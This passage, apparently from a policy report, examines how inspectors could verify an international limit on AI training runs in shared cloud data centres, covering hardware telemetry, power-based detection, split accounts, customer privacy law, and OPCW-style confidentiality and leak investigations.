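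Even these measurements can reveal information about other customers' work. In a test described in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), a customer with only part of a chip could read the power use of the whole chip. *Energon* (2025) describes how a customer might use power and heat readings to infer the design of a neighbour's model. In *NVBleed* (2025), researchers divided a four-chip machine in Google's cloud between two virtual machines, and a traffic counter in one showed patterns from work in the other. The attack in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) didn't need a direct link between chips. Its estimates of the length of another customer's chatbot replies had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the actual lengths.

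This research looked at customers who spy on each other, but an inspector could learn the same things by accident. For example, a record of one customer's power use may reflect a neighbouring customer's work. Inspectors should also run their test programs on machines that nobody else is using. Otherwise, every customer on the machine would have to trust that the programs weren't collecting its secrets.

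### Accounting for work that the treaty doesn't restrict

To rule out a forbidden run of 10^25 operations, or 6.9 million chip-hours, inspectors have to account for nearly every large block of chips. Most of the customers they check will therefore be innocent.

Some customers don't use AI at all, since the same chips can forecast weather or render animated films. Baker and colleagues list five ways to deal with such work. The customer could move it to other kinds of chips, or do the task with a neural network so that inspectors can check it as AI. Inspectors could also work with the host on a checking method designed for that task, classify the work from its code or data traffic, or look at it directly if it isn't sensitive.

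Moving a customer to other chips protects it completely, but may be slow and expensive. Using a neural network is realistic for weather forecasting but would make little sense for a film studio. Classification is the least disruptive option for most customers. Letting inspectors look at the work directly would suit a public weather service, which publishes its results anyway.

Inspecting a chatbot company could also expose its customers' secrets. To confirm that the company's chips were answering users, inspectors might want a trusted machine to recompute some of the answers, which would require someone to store users' messages. Baker and colleagues suggest exempting people and firms that own little data, and checking the identities of a sample to confirm that they are small. Larger firms could keep their own logs and produce them on request. However, small users might not notice if the company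 answered them with a smaller model than it declared, which would free chips for secret work.

### Recognising training without reading the code

Providers could leave most customers' files closed if they could recognise training by monitoring the hardware. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested this with nine built-in readings from Nvidia chips, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, their program separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that weren't training. If the fictional building's customers ran 1,000 non-training jobs a day, the program would wrongly flag about 31 of them.

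The program did worse when the researchers disguised training as other work in a way the program had not been shown beforehand. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the most difficult disguises. The method also depends on nobody tampering with the readings. Tampering would be hard for a customer who only rents the chips, but not for a provider working with the customer.

An instrument outside the chip avoids that weakness. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They could distinguish between training, ordinary use of a trained model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. But they also cite studies in which researchers used physical signals to recover a model's design and weights or to reconstruct users' text, so a probe that sensitive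 would need nearly as much supervision as an inspector.

A slower meter would be safer for customers. Chips that train a model together alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for this rhythm in the simulated power supply of a whole facility. With only two readings a second, the method found at least 96% of undisguised training runs and raised false alarms in 1% of the five-minute recordings with no training run. The best disguise tested hid 13% of runs for a full day, but required 93% more computing to train an equally good small model.

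Such a meter would be less useful in the fictional building. The declared run would produce the same rhythm as a forbidden one, so a meter on the main supply would detect training every day. The target run in the simulations also used 90% of the AI computing power, whereas the smallest forbidden run would need about 2,900 chips for 100 days, or 6% of the chips outside the declared run. Nobody has shown that the method could find such a small run. Inspectors would need a separate meter for each group of racks.

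They would also need a way to clear innocent customers. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a company testing a model on a large batch of questions may produce a similar rhythm, as may servers that only process users' prompts. The method also can't distinguish legal training from illegal training, so it should be used only to choose which customers to examine more closely.

### Customers' legal rights

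Amazon and Microsoft promise in their standard contracts to tell a customer before they give its data to a government, unless the law forbids it. Before a surprise inspection, a cheating customer could use this warning to erase files. A treaty law could instead require every cloud contract to state that inspectors may see certain usage records, and require the provider to tell customers after a visit if inspectors looked at their records.

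American law would probably require that someone be able to object before an inspection. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police read hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to contest a demand before a neutral decision-maker. A cloud provider's customer list is much like a guest register. But the ruling protected hotels, not their guests, so a treaty law would have to give customers their own right to complain.

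European data-protection law covers people, not companies, so it mostly doesn't cover a list of corporate customers. It does cover employees' names and internet addresses in the logs, as well as stored medical records. A cloud provider usually handles such data on the customer's instructions. The provider may depart from those instructions only if EU or national law requires it to, and must normally tell the customer first. The EU's restrictions on transfers abroad also apply to sending personal data to an international inspecting body. The treaty would therefore need supporting European legislation that states a purpose and limits what inspectors may collect.

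A contract clause in which customers consent to inspection would help with their own business records but not with other people's secrets. A hospital can't waive its patients' rights by signing a cloud contract. American health-privacy law binds a cloud provider that stores patients' records, even if the records are encrypted and the provider has no key. The provider may disclose the records where a law requires it, but Congress would have to pass one that covers inspections. In Switzerland, a bank's employee or agent who reveals customers' secrets can go to prison for up to three years. Forbidding inspectors to open any stored data would be much safer for hospitals and banks.

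Government customers may refuse even that. Heim and colleagues note that American rules require companies to keep arms-related data away from foreign persons, which would rule out most international inspectors. Harack and colleagues assume that future treaties may have to cover military and intelligence uses of AI, and design their verification schemes to work without revealing those uses. Until such schemes exist, a government could keep its secret work in a sealed hall, where inspectors would check only the number of chips and the hall's outside connections.

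Foreign customers also worry that the provider's government may use the inspection to learn about them. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), unregulated cloud access already gives the US government some insight into what Chinese technology companies are doing. However, CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, pointed out in June that US cloud providers had no binding duty to verify their customers or report on them. A bill before Congress that treats remote use of chips as an export could lead to such a duty. A treaty would also need to include this duty, but it should forbid officials from using the customer list for trade policy or spying.

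### How Europe's bank supervisors audit cloud providers

Banks have faced a similar problem, because their regulators want to inspect computers that the banks share with other companies. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires a bank's contracts for important services to give the bank and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The contracts must also let the parties agree on "alternative assurance levels" if an audit would affect other clients' rights.

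DORA's alternative to full access resembles managed access, but DORA doesn't explain which alternatives are good enough. In 2023 someone asked EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, whether the alternative applies only where full access would affect other clients. Someone later told EIOPA that Finnish telecom law forbids the access that DORA contracts require. EIOPA rejected both questions without answering them. An AI treaty should list acceptable alternatives in advance, because otherwise each provider's lawyers will come up with their own.

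European supervisors also oversee the most important providers directly. The EU's three financial supervisors decide which providers are critical and lead their oversight (EBA, *DORA oversight*). They published their first list on 18 November 2025 (National Law Review, *ESAs Publish List of Critical ICT Third Party Service Providers*, 2025). It names 19 providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle (Dudkowiak, *ESAs Publish First List of Critical ICT Providers Under DORA*).

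Before an on-site inspection, the lead supervisor must issue a decision that states the inspection's subject, purpose and starting date, the penalties for refusing, and the provider's right to go to court. The supervisor must also give reasonable notice, except in an emergency or where notice would defeat the inspection (act reproduced in Springlex, 2022). A treaty could copy these rules almost word for word. A written purpose gives other customers some protection, because the provider can refuse a request unrelated to it.

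Several banks can also share one audit. The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, which the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse started, sends a joint team of auditors from banks and insurers to large providers. One visit serves many clients, and fewer outsiders enter the building. Treaty members could accept one joint inspection instead of each sending a team, but they would have to decide who picks the inspectors. A question submitted to EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, described a provider that was owned by its client banks and whose general meeting approved the choice of audit firm. A rival state wouldn't accept inspectors chosen by a provider that an AI developer partly owned.

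A bank's auditor working under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) mostly wants to know whether the cloud provider secures its buildings, fixes its software and can recover from a failure. The auditor can check this without knowing what the provider's other customers are doing, but a treaty inspector needs to find out whether any of them is secretly training a model. DORA is therefore a good guide to how to conduct a visit, but a weaker guide to how much other customers would have to reveal.

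### Who would be exposed in the fictional building

Suppose the treaty leaves customers with fewer than 1,000 chips alone, and seven customers of the fictional provider are larger than that. The evidence each would have to supply depends on its work:

| Customer | Chips | Evidence inspectors would want | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot company | 18,000 | Chip-hours, network traffic, a repeated sample of answers | Demand for its service; users' messages if the trusted machine leaks |
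| National weather service | 6,000 | Job times that match its published forecasts | Very little |
| Foreign carmaker | 5,000 | Size of each training run, hashes of the starting weights | Progress of its self-driving project |
| Bank | 4,000 | Job times, network traffic | When it updates its trading models |
| Film studio | 3,000 | Job times, perhaps some sample frames | Scenes from an unreleased film |
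| Defence ministry | 2,500 | Chip count and outside connections of a sealed hall | Scale of its military computing |
| Hospital group | 1,500 | Chip count, network connections | Size of a research project |

Another 20 customers rent 300 chips each, and 100 rent 20 each. The remaining 2,000 chips are idle or under repair. So the inspection would directly affect seven of the 127 customers, but those seven use 80% of the chips.

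Two of the seven customers need to show inspectors very little. Over 100 days, the defence ministry had 6 million chip-hours and the hospital group had 3.6 million, so neither could have completed a forbidden run alone. Inspectors only need to confirm how many chips each of them has and that no fast connection joins its machines to anyone else's. The other five customers each had enough chips for a forbidden run.

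The provider and the inspectors could proceed as follows:

1. The provider adds the inspection clause to its contracts well before the first visit, so that customers who can't accept it have time to leave.
2. It moves the declared run into its own hall, with separate meters and logs. Inspectors of the developer then see nothing about other customers. If the separation left 5% of the building's chips idle, the provider would lose $24 million in rent over 100 days at $2 an hour.
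3. It gives each customer a code, as Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, suggest. The national authority keeps the list of real names.
4. It sorts the jobs. Under Seferis and Fist's method, a job counts as training if its total operations, its speed and the data flow between its machines all exceed set limits, and as possible training if only some of them do.
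5. The inspectors draw a random sample from every category, including the jobs that the provider cleared. National officials or a clean team open only those records.
6. The provider tells the affected customers afterwards what the inspectors saw.

Inspectors can sometimes identify a customer even when a code replaces its name. If "Customer 2" runs a huge job every six hours, just before the national forecast comes out, any inspector can guess that it is the national weather service. The provider could round start times to the nearest day, unless the inspectors' question depends on the hour. Each customer's code must also stay the same across visits and providers, so that inspectors can add up what that customer did in different places.

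Letting the provider sort the jobs keeps outsiders away from most records, but the provider doesn't want to lose a large customer by accusing it, so the sample has to include jobs it has cleared. Heim and colleagues similarly suggest spot checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring for riskier work. Seferis and Fist would rather flag too many jobs than too few. This is sensible for security, but it would regularly put the weather service under suspicion. The inspectors could agree on a standing explanation for the service's jobs and recheck it once a year.

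### Splitting a run to stay below the threshold

Now suppose that ten of the 20 customers with 300 chips are really the developer, using ten company names. Together they have 3,000 chips and therefore

3,000 × 2,400 = 7.2 million chip-hours,

which is enough for a forbidden run of 6.9 million. Every account is far below the 1,000-chip threshold, so the inspectors would leave all ten alone. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after the trick of making many small bank deposits to avoid the report that a large one would trigger.

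A patient developer could use a single account with 990 chips and finish the run in about 292 days. The threshold should therefore count a customer's chip-hours over a year or more, not just its chips on the day of the visit. Even that isn't enough in the carmaker's case. Its 5,000 chips could perform 1.7 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, which could train either several legal models or one illegal model in instalments, and the billing records would look the same. Hashes of the weights at the start and end of each run could show whether one run continued from another, provided a trusted machine checked that the declared weights were the real ones.

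To catch the ten fake companies, the provider would have to identify who owns and pays for each account, then add the accounts' jobs together. The developer could still use a different provider for each account. Seferis and Fist propose that providers report large jobs to a central body under common customer codes. They expect the politics to be harder than the technology, since the United States, China and the EU would all have to take part.

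Network traffic could also expose the scheme. A model trained with 10^25 operations would have about 290 billion parameters if it followed DeepMind's estimate of 20 training tokens per parameter. A full update would be 580 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Chips that train together normally exchange updates after every step, but small experiments have cut this communication by a factor of about 500. With that reduction and ten-second steps, each fake company would send an update every 83 minutes, or about 10 terabytes a day. A film studio might also send that much data, but not in regular bursts to the same nine companies. The provider can see this pattern from the volume and destination of the traffic without reading its contents.

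Seferis and Fist acknowledge that this check would fail if developers learned to train the parts of a large model almost independently. The experiments they cite used models of up to a billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. But Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that developers may arrange their hardware to avoid monitoring rules, and Harack and colleagues assume that training across many small sites will work well. Scher and Thiergart also think that a site with 5,000 chips may be too large to ignore.

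Negotiators could lower the threshold to 100 chips. The exempt customers would then have only 2,000 chips, or 4.8 million chip-hours, which is too few for a forbidden run in this building. But the inspectors would have to examine 20 more customers on every visit, and a developer could still combine small accounts across several buildings.

Random checks would disturb fewer people. The 120 small customers have 19.2 million chip-hours between them, and the forbidden run would take up 36% of that. If inspectors drew ten of those chip-hours at random, the chance of missing the run every time would be

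0.64^10 ≈ 0.01.

Ten draws would affect at most ten small customers. If inspectors failed to recognise the run in half of the records that contained it, they would need about 15 draws for a 95% chance of catching it. The developer couldn't avoid detection by using more accounts with fewer chips in each. Shavit (2023) proved in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that spreading a run over more chips doesn't lower the chance that a random sample of chips will include part of it. It therefore seems better to keep the 1,000-chip threshold for routine accounting and draw lots among everyone below it.

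No threshold would protect small customers under a much stricter treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would require approval and monitoring for any training run above 10^22 operations, which a customer with 20 chips could reach in about two weeks.

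## Storing the evidence and reporting the findings

By the end of their visit, the inspectors in the fictional case have the developer's logs for the disputed 200 hours, log entries from up to ten small customers and their own notes. If they take all this to an office abroad, a thief could steal it there without breaking into the data centre. The treaty's members will also want to know what the inspectors found, and some of them have AI developers that could use a rival's trade secrets.

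### Who labels the evidence

Under its Policy on Confidentiality, the OPCW (2017) treats information as confidential if the state that supplied it asks it to, or if the Director-General judges that disclosure could harm that state or the treaty. The OPCW then gives the information one of three labels. The last column below shows what each label might cover in an AI inspection.

| Label | Harm from a leak | Chemical examples | Possible AI equivalents |
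|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to the treaty, a state or a company | Routine declarations, general reports on inspections | A statement that a run exceeded a threshold |
| Protected | Possibly substantial damage | Inspection reports, site agreements, unpublished facts about production | Exact size of a run, chip-hours per coded customer |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples, process settings, customer lists | Code, weights, utilisation, customers' names |

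The inspected state chooses the label for whatever it provides. If inspectors find sensitive information without a label, they must treat it as Highly Protected until the state decides otherwise. Staff who combine several documents must give the result at least the highest label among them, and a higher one if the combination is more sensitive. An AI inspectorate would need this rule, because the fictional developer's chip count, training time and total operations looked harmless separately but together revealed its utilisation.

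Governments may not know which of a company's figures are valuable, so an AI treaty should let the company propose the confidentiality labels. Companies would probably propose the highest label for nearly everything, which would slow the work down. But if the labels worked like the OPCW's, they would determine how carefully staff handle a document, not who may read it, so the people who need the evidence could still see it. The OPCW's confidentiality policy also forbids states from using confidentiality to hide a violation.

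A confidentiality label lasts indefinitely unless the state sets an end date, and the OPCW can't lower it without that state's written consent. That may suit chemical processes that stay in use for decades, but many AI methods would stay labeled long after they had lost their value. An AI treaty could let labels lapse after three years unless the company explained what a competitor would still gain from the information.

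### Who may open it

Whatever their rank, OPCW employees may read only the confidential information their duties require, and they need written permission, case by case, for anything Highly Protected. The OPCW must notify a state at least 30 days before giving an employee access to confidential information about that state. Under a similar rule in an AI treaty, a developer could use those 30 days to check whether the employee had worked for a competitor.

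The OPCW also replaces facility names with codes where it can, and records who opened each item and when. To copy a Highly Protected document, an employee needs a senior colleague's recorded consent and must number every copy. These records would help an investigator trace a leaked file, but not a recipe that someone had memorised.

### Where to keep it, and for how long

The policy allows storage at OPCW headquarters or with the national authority. But a plant's most sensitive papers, such as diagrams of its production process, can often stay locked up at the site, so headquarters doesn't have to protect them.

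An inspectorate's headquarters is expensive to protect. In its annual report for 2024, the OPCW (2025) recalled an intrusion into its main building in December 2021. Three years later, it still needed €6 million of work to meet the United Nations' minimum standards for physical security. Half of that was for a new fence and intrusion detection, for which it had secured only €1 million. Hackers were also targeting its staff with sophisticated attacks. A developer would have good reason not to let an AI inspectorate with similar problems hold its code.

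Baker and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive data encrypted in its owner's country, perhaps for only a few days if a check finds no discrepancy. Another option is to store only a small random sample. Inspectors would do better to draw this sample from a list of hashes, without seeing the records, than to let the company keep the records whose hashes fall within a certain range. The company could make small changes to a record until its hash fell inside or outside that range, as it preferred.

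Storage is cheap enough that cost shouldn't be the deciding factor. If the fictional developer saved its 2 terabytes of weights every half hour for 100 days, it would have 4,800 copies totaling 9,600 terabytes. At the drive price that Baker and colleagues use, $90 for 2 terabytes, storing them would cost about $432,000, less than 0.2% of the $240 million assumed for the run. Real saved copies would be several times larger because they include other numbers that the training software needs to resume, but storing them would still cost little compared with the run.

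Baker and colleagues don't list joint control among their storage options, but it would work well with leaving evidence at the site. The digital equivalent of the two-key safe is an encrypted file for which each side holds half of the key. Neither side can read the file alone, but either can make it unreadable by claiming to have lost its half, which would tempt a developer that had cheated. Engineers could instead divide the key into three shares, any two of which would open the file, and give the third to a neutral state. The developer could then no longer block access, but the inspecting body and the neutral state could open the file without the developer.

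The two-part key seems better for code and weights, as long as the inspectors report a lost half as a refusal to cooperate. The three-part key would suit logs, which are less valuable to a thief and more likely to matter in a later dispute.

Someone also has to decide when to destroy the evidence. The OPCW's rules require a register of destroyed material and procedures for witnesses. If inspectors accidentally collect confidential information that has nothing to do with the treaty, they must return it to the state or destroy it under the state's supervision.

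Article 78 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires regulators to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, must secure it against hackers, and must delete it as soon as they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an agreement that protects it adequately. There is little public evidence of how well this works, partly because the European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began only in August 2026. The article sets no deadline for deletion, so a cautious official could keep data for years on the grounds that it might still be needed.

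If all the files were deleted soon after a visit and a whistleblower reported a hidden run a year later, the inspectors' hashes would be useless without the originals. The inspecting body could delete its own copies once its finding was final and keep only the hashes, while the developer kept the originals for perhaps five years. If the developer later failed to produce them, that would count against it.

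### What other governments receive

OPCW members have an unconditional right to the information they need to be sure that other members are complying, whatever its confidentiality label. This includes declarations. Under an AI treaty with the same rule, a rival government could read the fictional developer's declaration and pass it to its own companies. A confidentiality label wouldn't prevent this, so the treaty should keep valuable figures out of the declaration.

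Confidential material can also be exposed during transfer. An OPCW handbook from 2008 describes handing it over in a particular room at headquarters, in front of two staff members, and warns that e-mail, post and couriers don't meet the standards of the organisation's confidentiality policy. The OPCW has since built a secure electronic exchange, which it planned to use to send members its Verification Implementation Report for 2025 (OPCW, 2026). But only 66 of its 193 members had registered users at the end of 2024.

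Member states made ten recorded errors in handling confidential information that year, down from 25 the year before. The OPCW had trained national officials in the meantime. Ten errors are few for an organisation of that size, but a single error could reveal a developer's utilisation.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much confidential material the OPCW holds. The policy requires a separate yearly report on confidentiality, with an estimate of the number of items that staff received, produced, stored and passed on. The confidentiality section of the general report for 2024 gives no such estimate. Other parts of that report give a sense of the scale, with 5,502 declarable industrial facilities in 80 countries and 200 industrial inspections that took 2,223 inspector-days. An AI inspectorate would probably visit far fewer sites, but many of its files would be more valuable to a competitor.

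Releasing information outside the OPCW and its member governments requires a separate decision. The Director-General may publish general information that doesn't concern a particular state, and may publish unclassified information about a state with that state's consent. Even unclassified papers therefore aren't automatically public, and in 2024 the OPCW began marking them "OPCW OFFICIAL" (Melono, 2024, *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*).

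Confidential information can leave the organisation if the state it concerns agrees. Otherwise the members must decide, in the Executive Council or at their full conference, after the Director-General has drafted a proposal and removed details the recipient doesn't need. The Director-General must also seek the state's written consent, and the state may not withhold consent to avoid its treaty obligations. An AI treaty should explicitly allow a vote to override a refusal, because a state accused of cheating has a strong incentive to refuse.

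States sometimes want findings published. In 2024 Ukraine asked the OPCW to examine a grenade and soil from a trench near the front line. Two laboratories separately found a riot-control agent in the samples, and the OPCW published the full report at Ukraine's request.

### A verdict, a summary or the full evidence

The shortest possible report states only whether a country complied. The OPCW's public results for 2024 come close to this and don't name the plants inspected. Inspectors recorded no "uncertainties" in 200 industrial inspections, although 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention and 108 led to requests for more information in declarations. The verdict alone is usually enough when a country has complied, because few people will demand proof that a company obeyed the rules.

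A verdict without the evidence behind it is a poor way to accuse a government, because that government can call it political and others can't tell whether the inspectors found a hidden training run or misread a log. Leaving out the company's name may not protect the company, since there are only a handful of frontier developers.

A reasoned summary explains what the inspectors asked, how they checked it, how confident they are and what the host refused to show. A government with competent engineers can use it to judge whether the method was sound. The detail makes an accusation more credible but also gives a competitor more facts to combine.

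The inspecting body could instead show the full evidence to a small panel. In a closed session in February 1993, the IAEA's director, Hans Blix, showed the agency's 35-member board American satellite pictures of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. The board also heard that laboratory results contradicted North Korea's account of its plutonium. Three days later, the board demanded access to the sites. The private evidence persuaded a divided group of governments to act, but North Korea still refused access and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

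Thirty-five governments would be far too many to share a training recipe with. An AI treaty might instead have a panel of five engineers from countries without a frontier developer review it on site, under the same restrictions as a clean team. The treaty's other members would receive the panel's conclusion and any dissent, and would have to trust the panel about the evidence they could not see.

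It seems best to give every member a reasoned summary and to call the panel only if the inspectors allege a violation or can't resolve a serious doubt. Baker and colleagues propose a similar escalation for ambiguous findings. A verifier would first ask for clarification and then investigate more closely. If doubt remained, the parties could let compliance tests output more information and let more people read the company's declarations. The company's own employees would read them first, and if necessary the verifier would eventually read the company's code.

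### Deciding what to black out

California's SB 53 lets companies decide what to redact from the safety documents they publish. Since January 2026, the law has required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish reports on new models, and the large developers among them to publish their safety frameworks too. They may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years.

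No official has to approve a redaction before publication, although the state's attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks the law. There is little public evidence of how companies have used this freedom. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report on putting the law into practice, treats the required level of detail as a choice California still has to make. That choice affects redaction because a developer that writes vaguely enough has nothing to redact. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so better evidence may come from several states.

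Letting the company decide what is published is tolerable for documents it writes about itself, but would be a mistake for a report that may accuse it of breaking a treaty. This kind of control led to the 2026 dispute over what embedded evaluators could publish.

Under a treaty, the company could propose cuts through its national authority within the 48 hours suggested for clean teams, giving a reason for each. The head of the inspecting body would accept a cut if the company could explain what a competitor would do differently after reading the passage. If they disagreed, a referee with access to the full text would decide within a set time, such as five days. The inspecting body would still publish its conclusion on schedule, with the disputed passages redacted in the meantime, so that a company could not delay an accusation by objecting to it.

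The referees would need practice, since disputes may be rare. The OPCW has a standing commission for disputes about confidentiality. According to Melono, its members planned a mock case for 2024 with help from the Permanent Court of Arbitration.

Readers of a redacted report should know that something is missing and whether it affects the conclusion, but the size of a redaction can reveal something about the hidden text. A competitor who sees a black bar one digit wide can infer that the hidden percentage is below 10. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois showed that the exact spacing of the remaining letters in a PDF can sometimes identify a hidden name. Replacing the removed text with a standard phrase such as "efficiency figure removed" avoids both problems.

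A withheld name may still be easy to guess. The OPCW's list of countries that once declared chemical weapons names seven and calls the eighth "a State Party", because that country wants its identity treated as highly protected. The country is widely believed to be South Korea. The OPCW also lets authors put all confidential material in a separate annex, so the main text needs no visible gaps. This would work well for most AI findings, provided the main text stated what kinds of evidence the annex contained.

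### One finding, written twice

Suppose the fictional developer finally allowed a trusted machine to rerun three random segments from the disputed 200 hours, and all three passed. An inspector drafts this summary for the treaty's members:

> We examined 200 hours in which the network traffic changed. The developer said the change came from moving to longer passages of text. A trusted machine reran three random segments, and all three matched. If the developer had used all its chips for a forbidden run during part of this period, we would have had a 97% chance of catching it.

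The second sentence tells competitors when and for how long the developer trained on longer passages, which is part of its method. The last sentence is worse, even though it doesn't mention utilisation. A competitor can work backwards from the 3% chance that all three segments would have missed the forbidden run. The cube root of 0.03 is about 0.31, so the run would have needed the other 69% of the period. The developer declared 50,000 chips, which supply 10 million chip-hours in 200 hours, and 69% of that is 6.9 million. The treaty's limit for undeclared runs is public, so the competitor can calculate how much each chip does in an hour:

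10^25 ÷ 6.9 million ≈ 1.45 × 10^18 operations.

The chip would perform 3.6 × 10^18 operations at its advertised peak, so the developer's utilisation is about 40%. The competitor has now recovered the secret figure that the inspector used to calculate the probability. Rounding the probability to the nearest whole percentage point didn't help much, because any value that rounds to 97% gives a utilisation between 39% and 41%.

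A safer summary would read:

> We asked whether the declared run accounted for the chips' work during a period of unusual network traffic. The developer withheld its code and offered a rerun instead. A trusted machine repeated three segments that we chose at random. All three matched the deposited hashes and accounted for nearly all of the chips' time. Under the treaty's standard assumptions, this check had a 91% chance of catching a forbidden run that used all the chips. A confidential annex contains the dates, the developer's explanation and its efficiency figures, none of which changes our finding.

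The standard assumption is that every developer achieves 50% utilisation. At that rate, a forbidden run would need about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 56% of the period, and the chance that three segments would all miss it is 0.44^3, or about 9%. A competitor who worked backwards would recover only the 50% already published in the treaty. The assumed figure must be at least as high as the utilisation any developer achieves, or the report will overstate how likely the check was to detect a forbidden run.

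The safer report gives a lower probability because its assumption is deliberately cautious. If other members wanted more assurance, the inspectors could rerun a fourth segment, which would take about another day on the trusted cluster and raise the reported probability to 96%.

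## Investigating a leak and compensating the company

A carefully worded report won't protect the developer if someone who read its code reveals what was in it. Suppose three inspectors in the fictional case read training code containing a method that halves the computing a model needs by letting it learn more from each token. A year after the visit, a foreign rival cuts its prices by almost half. The developer suspects that an inspector passed on the method, but it has no stolen file as evidence and can't look at the rival's code.

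### From suspicion to suspects

The developer can't order an investigation itself. Under the CWC, the OPCW's Director-General must investigate if a member state alleges a breach of confidentiality, or if there is "sufficient indication" of one, which the OPCW defines as facts that would support a reasonable belief that someone broke the rules. The developer would therefore normally have to persuade its own government first. The government should then explain, if it can, what leaked, when and where, and what damage the leak might do.

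An inspector can also break the rules without leaking anything, by handling confidential material so carelessly that disclosure becomes a clear risk. This rule would help a developer that could prove an inspector carried notes out of the building but not who read them afterwards.

Access records would show which three inspectors opened the code, but many of the developer's own staff know the method too. If 200 employees know it, and everyone is equally likely to have leaked it, the chance that the leak came from an inspector is 3 in 203, or about 1.5%. The developer would have to rule out its own people, especially those who had left for the rival, before anyone took its accusation seriously.

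Preparing before the visit could make a leak easier to trace. Each inspector could read a copy of the code with slightly different comments and its own dummy settings that don't affect the training. A referee would keep the list of differences and confirm that all the copies run identically, since otherwise the inspectors would be examining doctored evidence. If a dummy setting later turned up in a rival's code, it would identify the inspector whose copy contained it. This works well against someone who copies code, but a thief who understood the training method would write new code without the dummy settings.

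### Investigation and discipline

The Director-General starts with a preliminary review. If there is a case to answer, the Director-General informs the Executive Council and can suspend the suspect, stop their pay or cut off their access to files. Investigators may interview staff, ask governments how they handled the information, and consult company representatives whom a government has nominated. The final report has to cover whether the leak was deliberate, how much damage it did and whether anyone profited.

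The OPCW's investigators, however, can't search a suspect's home or bank account, and they may not use coercion. States only have to cooperate "to the extent possible". If an investigation takes more than three months, the Director-General should report on progress, but there is no final deadline.

The OPCW can discipline serving staff under its ordinary staff rules. It can formally censure former staff, bar them from working there again or take away financial entitlements, such as benefits from its staff savings fund. These penalties would not deter a former inspector whom a rival was paying $3 million a year.

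### What the Douma inquiry found

The best-documented OPCW leak inquiry began with a dispute over an attack that killed dozens of people in Douma, Syria, in April 2018. In March 2019, the OPCW reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon there. Two months later, a website published an OPCW inspector's internal assessment that two gas cylinders at the scene had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from the air. Supporters of the Syrian government treated the assessment as proof that rebels had staged the attack.

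The OPCW's deputy head led the inquiry with two outside investigators (Melono, 2020, *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*). Between July 2019 and February 2020, they interviewed 29 people and examined emails and other electronic evidence. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) describes their findings on two former employees, identified as Inspectors A and B.

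Inspector A wrote the assessment with help from university professors, after a team leader had forbidden contact with outsiders. The inspector gave the professors a USB drive containing Highly Protected documents and images. Inspector A also showed the assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it, but refused to name them. Inspector B left the OPCW in August 2018 but continued to discuss confidential material with its staff. The investigators concluded that both had deliberately broken the confidentiality rules, but they couldn't establish who had given the document to the website.

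The OPCW censured both inspectors in 2020. Inspector B, Brendan Whelan, appealed to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. In late 2025 the tribunal decided that the OPCW hadn't followed due process and awarded Whelan €20,000, according to *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them* (2026). He had first asked for €350,000.

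Whelan (2026) adds that the OPCW had imposed a lifetime ban on working there, which the tribunal ordered it to reverse. The tribunal ruled on the disciplinary procedure, not on what happened in Douma, so Whelan goes too far in presenting the ruling as support for a wider charge that managers suppressed evidence about it.

The inquiry suggests that a company may struggle to trace a leak. Investigators had a USB drive, emails and 29 witnesses, and could prove that people had mishandled documents, but not who had published one. If an inspector memorised the fictional developer's method, investigators might not even have a USB drive to examine. The ruling also shows that a tribunal can overturn a penalty more than five years later because the disciplinary process was badly run, even if the breach was real.

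The OPCW was also investigating critics of its own work, which made its motives easy to question. Syria sent the OPCW questions about the inquiry and asked it to publish them (Syrian Mission to the OPCW, *Note Verbal*, 2020). To make it easier to tell inspectors who steal trade secrets from those who dissent, an AI inspectorate should have an outside body investigate leaks and provide a separate channel for inspectors who believe that managers have suppressed a finding.

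### Leaks by governments

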